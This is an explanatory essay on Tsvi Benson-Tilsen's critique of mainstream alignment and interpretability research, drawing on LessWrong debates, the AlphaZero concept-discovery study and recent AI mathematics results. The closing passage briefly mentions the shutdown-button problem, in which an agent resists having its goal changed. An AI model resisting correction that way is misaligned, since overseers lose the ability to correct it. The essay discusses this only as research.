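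In a LessWrong thread later in 2024, a participant objected that their brain lies to them at every opportunity, and that much depends on how faithfully people remember their own thought processes. Benson-Tilsen answered that this makes the work hard but that introspection still provides feedback. He also said that introspection in his sense differs little from rigorous philosophical argument. This is a reasonable defence of the work on space, where others can try the same thought and check the reasoning. It is weaker for claims about what caused a thought, since a person's account of the cause can be consistent and still wrong.

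The method also risks the kind of projection that Benson-Tilsen warned about with the bat. He wants principles that hold for an AGI as well as for people. Green can write and run any program, whereas people can change only some of their habits of thought, so they may mistake features that all human minds share for features of minds in general.

### Patterns that came before the theory

Red makes an exception for neuroscience done with good taste, and gives Steven Byrnes, who uses neuroscience to study AI safety, as an example. In the comments, Benson-Tilsen said that studying how people parse sentences is useful but isn't a good way to understand the core of how minds work. Byrnes, who had found linguistics a rich source of ideas about much more than language, asked why.

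Benson-Tilsen replied that he is suspicious of legible phenomena in general, meaning those that people can easily relate to many things, especially standard ones. He argues that if the core of a subject is alien to people, whatever they find legible is almost certainly some distance from that core. For example, Python translates a program into bytecode before running it. Bytecode has plenty of structure, but much of it comes from the translation, and studying it reveals little about the ideas in that particular program. Similarly, the rules for which sounds can follow one another in a language depend on mouths and ears, and are a poor guide to how people form ideas.

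Byrnes agreed that it is much harder to get from observations to a theory than from a theory to observations. In 2021 he spent a day trying to understand schizophrenia and gave up. When he returned a year later with a better theory of the brain, the condition fit at once and enriched the theory. Which facts help depends on how developed a theory is, and he saw no reason why legible facts should be systematically worse. For example, people who feel cold may go upstairs and put on a sweater. This is as legible as any fact, and anyone starting on a theory of motivation needs such examples in mind.

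Benson-Tilsen answered that they should have it in mind, but that the forces that move the world are things like religious belief, curiosity, resentment and mathematics, which theories built on sweaters don't describe well. He added that people select facts because they are legible, which is a reason to doubt that those facts are close to the core, and that data can't guarantee that anyone will form the idea they need.

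Byrnes then gave an example from biology. Naturalists before Darwin had mostly wrong explanations for what they observed, but they gave him the concepts of "species", "life cycle" and "reproduction". These concepts condensed many observations, such as one bird mating with another that later lays eggs, into a smaller number of things to explain. Byrnes thinks Darwin would have had a much harder time without them. In the same way, a theory of ideas could use the patterns that linguists have found.

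This is compatible with Benson-Tilsen's use of biology before Darwin. Byrnes said that legible work can also distract people from building a theory or give them a false sense of progress. Benson-Tilsen would not ignore any of that work, but he thinks the field is moving too slowly. He would therefore raise the share of effort spent on questioning basic assumptions and studying one's own thinking from 0–2 per cent to 50–80 per cent. We can't tell from Darwin's example whether that share is right, because the naturalists had no deadline.

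### Physics as an alien computer

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who works on interpretability, agreed with about half of the dialogue. He replied that people have already deciphered one alien computer, the physical world. It turned out to be unlike anything earlier generations had imagined, and Vaintrob says physicists came to understand it mostly by adjusting old models, collecting data and investigating whatever didn't fit.

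Vaintrob's main example is quantum mechanics, though he calls his account of it somewhat cartoonish. After Max Planck proposed in 1900 that energy comes in fixed amounts, physicists spent 25 years assembling rules for which orbits an electron could have. The rules roughly matched the measurements, but everyone admitted that they made no sense. Werner Heisenberg then arranged numbers from this theory into matrices, grids with their own rules of multiplication, and found a more satisfying explanation of many of the same results. Vaintrob adds that physicists often reach the same theory by different and untidy routes, such as starting from waves or from particles, so they don't need the right concept first.

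Some commenters replied that physics is a favourable case because physicists have almost unlimited data and can easily check a theory, so they can start from nearly any belief and still correct it. Vaintrob answered that interpretability has even more of both advantages, since researchers can run a network as often as they like and inspect every number in it. He conceded that some goals of interpretability are inherently complex and that networks are messier and less open to elegant mathematics.

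Another commenter thought physics is easy because physicists can understand a large system from its parts. Biologists understand single neurons well but not groups of them, and economists can understand two markets separately and still be surprised by how they interact. If networks are more like brains than like atoms, rough models of small parts may not be enough to understand the whole. Another objection was that physicists have deciphered only one program, the laws of one universe.

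The dialogue contains a reply, in which Red compares Blue's search for correlations to Michael Faraday's study of electromagnetism with magnets and wires. Red says that Faraday was working "pretty close to the guts" of the phenomenon. The memory readings are much further from the hash table. But the physicists who studied atoms had to infer what happened inside the atom from the light it gave off, which is closer to Green's position than to Faraday's. Quantum mechanics is therefore good evidence that people can get a very strange idea from indirect data, though it took a generation of physicists to do so.

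### Reading new ideas out of AlphaZero

In the 2024 thread, Benson-Tilsen predicted that researchers who applied mechanistic interpretability to minds would make some easy gains and then reach points where their methods stopped working. The new methods that worked would increasingly involve researchers finding a new way to understand their own thinking and then looking for something like it in the AI. Even this would "completely grind to a halt" once the AI had concepts and ways of thinking that were new to humanity. He gave no dates, and the forecast applies only to systems that are minds, which he thinks current ones aren't.

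Chess offers a partial test, because programs play it far better than people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked inside it for concepts that chess players already use, and found many strong matches that had emerged during training. This fits Benson-Tilsen's second moral, since people and the machine had reached some of the same ideas by working on the same game. The study is only a weak test of his prediction, because the researchers were looking for concepts they already knew.

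*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for ideas that people don't have. AlphaZero considers many lines of play before it moves, so the researchers compared the line it preferred with worse ones. They wrote the network's activations at each step as z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for a worse one. They searched for a list of numbers v, mostly zeros, such that v·z⁺ was higher than v·z⁻ at every step. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Such a v marks something that the preferred line increases. To find things that the preferred line avoids, they reversed the comparison.

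The search produced many candidates, and the researchers filtered them twice. They first kept a candidate only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and then do better on new examples, which removed 97.6 per cent. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not reconstruct v more accurately than patterns from human games, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

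Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. All four improved. The one with the lowest initial score went from 0 to 5 correct out of 12, and the one with the highest went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they went from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

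In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the enemy king, then retreated it to the same square. White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would have lost without the pawn move.

The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty and that the training may have just prompted the players to look for strange moves. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other surprising positions, which would have helped to test these explanations. A chess blogger suggests that the grandmasters may have missed moves at first because they lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate, not its concepts. According to the blogger, people often know an idea and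 spot it on the board but miss a critical move further on.

It is also unclear how new the ideas are. Schut and colleagues say the ideas combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways, and they measure novelty by comparing patterns in games rather than what players understand. Benson-Tilsen met a similar problem when he imagined testing an AI by removing angular momentum from its training data and seeing whether it reinvented the concept. He later called the example confused because he couldn't say which related ideas to remove as well. He wrote that most concepts are spread out through intellectual history. He would take it as a sign that an AI can form new concepts if it invented many mathematical ones that mathematicians found about as interesting as human ones.

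Another team reported in 2025 that neural chess engines perform far worse in Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in random positions. The same strategic ideas still apply, so the team suspects that the engines may have memorised patterns instead of learning principles. If that were also true of AlphaZero, some of its apparent concepts might be memorised patterns tied to familiar positions.

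Even so, the AlphaZero study counts against the strongest reading of the prediction. The researchers started from a network's internals, without knowing what they would find, and produced examples from which experts seem to have learned something. By the dialogue's standards, though, the understanding is incomplete. The grandmasters could apply the ideas to new positions, but the method doesn't describe the ideas in words, and the researchers struggled to say what the examples of a single concept had in common. The grandmasters also never saw the network's activations. They studied positions and moves, the level at which chess is organised, after years of playing the game, as Red would have advised.

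Benson-Tilsen would probably give the study little weight, since he doesn't count even language models as minds. In the thread he sketched a more relevant experiment. An AI plays gambling games and makes simple predictions, but has no explicit idea of Bayesian reasoning, which is revising probabilities based on evidence. Researchers who can see only parts of the AI's internals have to notice this kind of reasoning developing in many places before the AI makes it explicit. He called this the easy version if the researchers already know about Bayesian reasoning. He didn't necessarily recommend the experiment, because he favours theory.

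## The dispute over streetlighting

Benson-Tilsen has given a good defence of the research he criticises. In the 2025 discussion where he called his own method "barely anything", he imagined asking alignment researchers how their daily work would help stop an AGI from killing everyone. In his experience, they often end up saying that they don't know how to make an aligned AI, but that some topic, such as planning or uncertainty, seems relevant. They say they have made a small part of that topic precise enough to study with mathematics or a computer program. They will work on it for a week, a month or a year, then ask what it has taught them about the whole topic.

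These researchers can appeal to the history of science. Scientists and mathematicians have usually started from what they knew, followed whatever was interesting and tractable, and kept larger goals roughly in mind. The central problems of a subject turn up everywhere, so people who work this way reach them eventually, and by then they are more skilled and know the area. Benson-Tilsen counts this as streetlighting in a very broad sense and calls the position "largely correct". In the comments on the alien computer dialogue, he said this may be the only strategy known to work.

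He objects that it is probably too slow for alignment. In the same comments he explained that when he calls a line of research "not a good way" to understand minds, he means that it doesn't belong in a portfolio aimed at solving the problem in 30 years, though it might well belong in one aimed at 300 years.

This argument works only if AGI arrives neither too soon nor too late. If it arrives in five years, theory that takes 30 years is as useless as theory that takes 300, and if it arrives in 300 years, ordinary science will do. Benson-Tilsen thinks a date in between is quite possible. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with the alignment researcher Abram Demski, he argues that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years, and that people trying to reduce the danger put too much effort into plans that help only if it comes that soon. *Views on when AGI comes and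 on strategy to reduce existential risk* also calls for work that would pay off if AGI takes 20 or 50 years. Even then, his proposal helps only if questioning basic concepts is faster than ordinary research, and nobody has tested that.

### A warning to newcomers

In 2024 he argued the point at length in comments on a LessWrong post about the talent needs of technical AI safety teams. He wanted all newcomers to know that mainstream alignment research has more money, people and feedback than theory, but is "inevitably streetlighting".

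One commenter partly agreed, but thought interpretability researchers could choose problems closer to the hard part, such as ontology identification, which means finding out what concepts an AI uses to represent the world. Benson-Tilsen replied that experimental work on this is "pretty useless" because researchers look for concepts they already recognise. He said they don't deal with Doppelgängers, or with new ideas that reorganise many parts of a mind at once. He compared this kind of reorganisation to rewriting a whole program in a different style, rather than adding one function.

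The commenter had also said that such work might help existing alignment agendas, and Benson-Tilsen denied that there are any. He gave the example of someone who proposes to reach Proxima Centauri by building a very fast engine and pointing it at the star. He doesn't think that person has an agenda if they never mention slowing down, steering, shielding the crew from cosmic rays or finding a habitable planet.

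Another commenter thought that interpretability was at least moving towards the problems Benson-Tilsen cares about. Critics were already raising something like the Doppelgänger problem against sparse autoencoders, networks that try to break another network's activations into features people can recognise. Researchers who study how a network's structure develops during training might come across large reorganisations. The commenter conceded that some people would settle for quick fixes, but expected others to show that theory has practical uses, which would attract funding.

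Benson-Tilsen asked what the response to the Doppelgänger criticism was, and whether any results came close to the core difficulties. The commenter knew of no clear progress and was defending only the direction of the field. Benson-Tilsen took this to mean that researchers would like to think about the hard problems later, and said "that's what streetlighting looks like". He granted that easier work builds knowledge and tools and can explain away oddities that would otherwise distract people. But he wanted researchers to distinguish what they are addressing now from what they might address one day. That is a fair demand, and researchers could accept it without changing what they work on.

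### Building a streetlight

The commenter faul_sname saw no reason why the neglected questions couldn't be studied by experiment. Researchers could, for example, compare the features that networks form when they learn from images with those that networks form when they learn from text. Faul_sname would be very surprised if the two sets matched one to one. Benson-Tilsen admitted he was partly joking when he replied that "when people try to study it empirically, instead they do something else".

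Faul_sname had a simpler explanation. Perhaps 100 to 1,000 people in the world worked on interpretability full time, so nobody had got to most of the questions yet. "None of the topics are under the streetlight until someone builds the streetlight," faul_sname wrote. Benson-Tilsen thought this was worth trying, though he said that there is no guarantee of a pleasant route to the important questions. He admitted that it is hard to be confident that no such route exists, but claimed that there are too few for researchers to find one by continuing to choose projects as they do now.

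They then tried to design an experiment. Faul_sname suggested training a model on simple tasks in two styles of programming, then teaching it to write documentation for only one of them. One could predict that it would fail to document programs in the other style. Faul_sname doubted that this captured Benson-Tilsen's idea. Benson-Tilsen agreed, because the experiment tests what a model can do and he was asking what an observer could detect. He suggested studying an AI that picks up probabilistic reasoning before it has the idea explicitly. Faul_sname also wanted to see research like that, outside the areas usually studied, though on a smaller scale to begin with.

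They disagreed more sharply about whether anyone can identify the hard part in advance. Faul_sname compared the field to climbers who plan for the hardest stretch of a mountain before reaching base camp, when what looks hard may turn out to be easy. Benson-Tilsen replied that one can rule out routes from a distance, with arguments like "any solution would have to address X". The Proxima Centauri plan shows that he has a point, since anyone can see that the crew will have to slow down, whatever engine they use. But similar arguments about AI deserve less confidence, because everybody understands "slow down", while Benson-Tilsen himself thinks that words like "mind" and "want", which the AI arguments rely on, are confused.

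Faul_sname also asked whether Benson-Tilsen thought current research was irrelevant or merely incomplete. Dictionary learning, the technique behind sparse autoencoders, only describes what is in a network, but Anthropic turned up a single feature found this way to make a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Benson-Tilsen said such research was doomed because the researchers weren't trying to reach the goal at all. Faul_sname thought they were testing tools for a later attempt.

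faul_sname asked how a theorist would get feedback from reality. Benson-Tilsen called the question too narrow, because ideas about minds should also suggest how to design one. He proposed introspection as the source of feedback, but a design idea gets a serious test only when somebody builds something with it.

The practical disagreement was about money. Benson-Tilsen wanted to move a lot of it to talented newcomers who would approach the core problems independently, even at the expense of existing research. Faul_sname would have supported this if resources were unlimited but was unsure when they were limited. Faul_sname added that theorists would find funding more easily if they showed that their ideas predict experimental results.

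### Whether language models are minds

Faul_sname expected the most useful research to come from people who try something very simple, get a strange result and investigate it. Benson-Tilsen agreed, provided they are studying the right kind of object. He thinks they aren't, because he doesn't consider language models to be minds. Much of the dispute depends on whether these models work in roughly the same way as a future AGI. If they do, researchers can learn about the right subject from even unambitious experiments. Otherwise, they can do excellent work for decades and learn little about what matters.

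By a mind he means more than a system that gives good answers. *Views on when AGI comes* describes AGI as something that affects the world as humanity does, by figuring out how to figure things out. In the dialogue with Demski, he distinguishes copying an idea from getting it "originarily", by being its origin, even if others had it first. He thinks children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word "chair" to it, and that language models don't do this. As evidence, he pointed to the models' poor performance on novel tasks, the huge amounts of data they need, and how much less they did with their knowledge than a person who knew as much could do.

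Demski agreed that models had these weaknesses in 2025. They could explain category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly new way. When they tried to prove new theorems, they often assumed the conclusion in a hidden step. He didn't think the weaknesses were fundamental. A model trained only to imitate text can do no better than the people who wrote it. Training on human ratings raises that limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on problems with checkable answers raises it further. He also cited an experiment in which models given only the inputs and outputs of an unknown function could sometimes write its code.

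Demski also argued that AI developers don't need a full theory of intelligence, since they can fix one shortcoming at a time and try again after each failure. People working on safety may not get a second attempt. He added that models might speed up AI research long before they match people at everything.

Benson-Tilsen has since been more specific about what models lack. He has no strong reason to deny that they have the mental states needed for grammar, or for knowing that Baghdad is the capital of Iraq. He thinks they lack the deeper processes that generate concepts, which people need for new science. Another LessWrong user brought up AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that had found a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to programs and an automatic test keeps the best ones. Benson-Tilsen asked whether any of its results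 came from something other than "chewing through bits of algebraicness", by which he seems to mean searching within fixed formal rules. The user didn't think so. He said that an AI that originated mathematical concepts would be a fairly strong sign of general intelligence.

In 2026 a reader asked whether his view had changed now that models were solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He replied, "Very little / hard to evaluate." He said he would find it "surprising / alarming / confusing" if mathematicians began taking many concepts from models' reasoning and using them in further theory, though even this might not be much of a step towards general intelligence.

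### What the new proofs change

Models have since done much more. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes Claude's attempt in August to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. The function is closely connected to the prime numbers. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of these zeros lie on the line. Claude did not prove the conjecture, but it raised the figure to 67.2 per cent. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language for computer-checked proofs and its library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification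 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Benson-Tilsen can reply that proving an old conjecture is different from creating a new concept, and he set that standard before these results. An earlier case gives him some support. An OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's conjectured limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues trace the crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians, "at least in retrospect". Claude's August result also drew on decades of earlier research.

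His opponents can point out that mathematicians often make progress by seeing that a known idea applies somewhere unexpected. Physics World describes another Erdős problem that people had worked on for 60 years. A model left the usual starting point in probability theory and found a proof of less than a page. Claude also solved an open problem that Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, had spent several weeks on. Willison (2026) quotes Knuth celebrating an advance in "creative problem solving".

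The proofs seriously weaken one part of Benson-Tilsen's case, the claim that models do badly at novel tasks. They provide less evidence about how models learn or how much data they need. His standard can also provide evidence that a model has a mind, but not that it lacks one, because many human mathematicians never introduce a concept that others adopt, and they obviously have minds.

If Benson-Tilsen were wrong about current models, he would lose his main reason for calling experiments on them irrelevant. But he also expects interpretability to stall once an AI has ideas that are new to people. If current models could already form such ideas, that problem would come sooner and leave less time to develop the theory he wants.

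### Advice for people who still want to try

In November 2025 Benson-Tilsen published *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, which sets out how newcomers should work. He wrote it in a day and says it comes without evidence or justification. He begins by saying he doesn't especially think people should attempt the problem. He thinks it is more important to stop research that makes AI more capable, and he considers alignment so hard that raising human intelligence is a better investment.

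For those who go ahead, one of Benson-Tilsen's main recommendations is a game in which a builder proposes a way to make a safe AGI and a breaker finds out why it can't work. Ḥaḥam and Rasha play it in the dialogue on honesty. Benson-Tilsen suggests breaking five proposals before doing much else, and playing perhaps five or ten times as much as one otherwise would. He advises beginners to work on full proposals, because someone planning a single component can shift the hard part of the problem to the components left out.

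Benson-Tilsen says they should also question things that don't look like questions, such as what truth or a concept is, and notice which beliefs they have taken from others. He warns that people often ask "what even is alignment?" only because that assumption is the easiest to question, and because asking lets them avoid listening to what others have learned. When an idea fails, they should draw a very broad conclusion and then attack it. For instance, someone who decides that a chess program is too simple to teach them about minds should consider whether the same is true of everything that isn't like a mind. He knows that such broad claims are more likely to be wrong. His claim about language models is a broad claim of this kind, so by his own advice people should keep attacking it.

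In the comments he offered an analogy, which he called tacky, about people with ancient Greek technology trying to reach the Moon. He compared most leading alignment research to making nicer sketches of the Moon with the naked eye. Some interpretability, he said, is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes and then to camera lenses, which would help a little. In one interpretability experiment, researchers used "cheese vectors" to change the activations of a maze-solving network so that it ignored the cheese. He compared these vectors to mixing random substances, which, with enough tries, may produce an explosive and later a rocket fuel.

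He was hardly more hopeful about agent foundations, his own former field. He compared most of it to "mathematicians screwing around", which eventually leads to calculus but takes a very long time. The last item in the analogy is something that would solve alignment within 50 years, but he doesn't know what it is and, as far as he knows, neither does anyone else. So the analogy illustrates his view but gives no reason to believe that a faster method exists. When a commenter proposed a debate with someone more optimistic about agent foundations, he was willing, but called his position "basically just a guess about methodology about theory".

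He also said the analogy wasn't meant as an attack on current research. Some of that research makes the risks of AI easier for others to see, which could help slow AI development, and he thinks really good work of this kind may be worth more than actual alignment research.

Another commenter questioned his hopes for newcomers because the ability to do this work is hard to recognise. Benson-Tilsen called this a big problem. The obvious test is to pay people for one to four years of independent investigation, but that is expensive. There is little evidence behind his proposal to move a lot of money. He had suggested to about ten people that they take a job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch, but he didn't know whether this had worked for anyone, except perhaps for a few who ended up at MIRI, himself included.

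### An argument about a slogan

In the discussion of *We are confused about agency*, its author described AI safety as an engineering problem like the Moon landing, in which people overcame known barriers instead of looking for a new paradigm. A commenter replied that engineers facing such a problem would already understand the relevant principles, and put AI safety at about the stage of the rocket equation, which relates a rocket's change in speed to its fuel and exhaust. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published that equation in 1903, 66 years before the first landing. The Greeks in Benson-Tilsen's comparison lived some two thousand years before the landing. The comparisons imply very different amounts of missing science, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure how much is missing.

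The post's title is a common phrase among people around MIRI, who usually offer it as a reason to delay AI until certain mathematical research is done. The author thinks they use it partly to signal membership, and asks who "we" are. If "we" means everyone, the speaker needs to know a great deal of scholarship to be sure the claim is true. If "we" means humanity as a whole, some specialists may understand agency perfectly well, and the remedy is education.

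Benson-Tilsen said he was "pretty confident" that everyone is confused. He had searched several fields for the missing understanding and found very little. He admitted he was only one person, but thought the conclusion would be fairly safe if many others also searched and failed. Failed searches are some evidence, though by his own account people find it hard to notice a concept they lack, and they could also fail to recognise it in somebody else's work.

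The commenter who compared today's researchers to physicists before Einstein rejected the label "preparadigmatic", arguing that the field already has a paradigm, expected utility maximisation. The author replied that this paradigm works well for ideal agents but may have no tidy counterpart for limited ones. Another argument was that a theory of limited agents should turn into the ideal theory as the limits are removed. The author accepted this as a condition on any theory of limited agents, but the condition doesn't show that such a theory exists.

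Benson-Tilsen and the author disagreed less than the slogan suggests. The author thinks that someone could combine the existing fields into an account that explains agency nearly as well as evolution and genetics explain biology. Benson-Tilsen called that "kind of a low bar" and said that the two of them might not disagree. Biologists in 1900 already had the theory of evolution but knew nothing of the networks through which genes switch one another on and off.

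Some readers wanted a better slogan. One suggested saying that the practical science of minds is far behind the physics of solids and liquids, because talk of confusion makes people think of doubts about utility theory. Another wanted the clarity that a nuclear engineer has about a plant, knowing how much power it will produce and being able to predict how it might fail. The author preferred to say that we are confused about AI alignment.

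Benson-Tilsen objected that this would leave out something important. He thinks people don't understand agents and their goals even when nobody tries to change the goals. The shutdown button fits the author's version better, since MIRI's researchers got stuck only when they wanted people to be able to switch the agent's goal. But that agent was defined on paper, and Benson-Tilsen considers such agents a poor guide to real minds.
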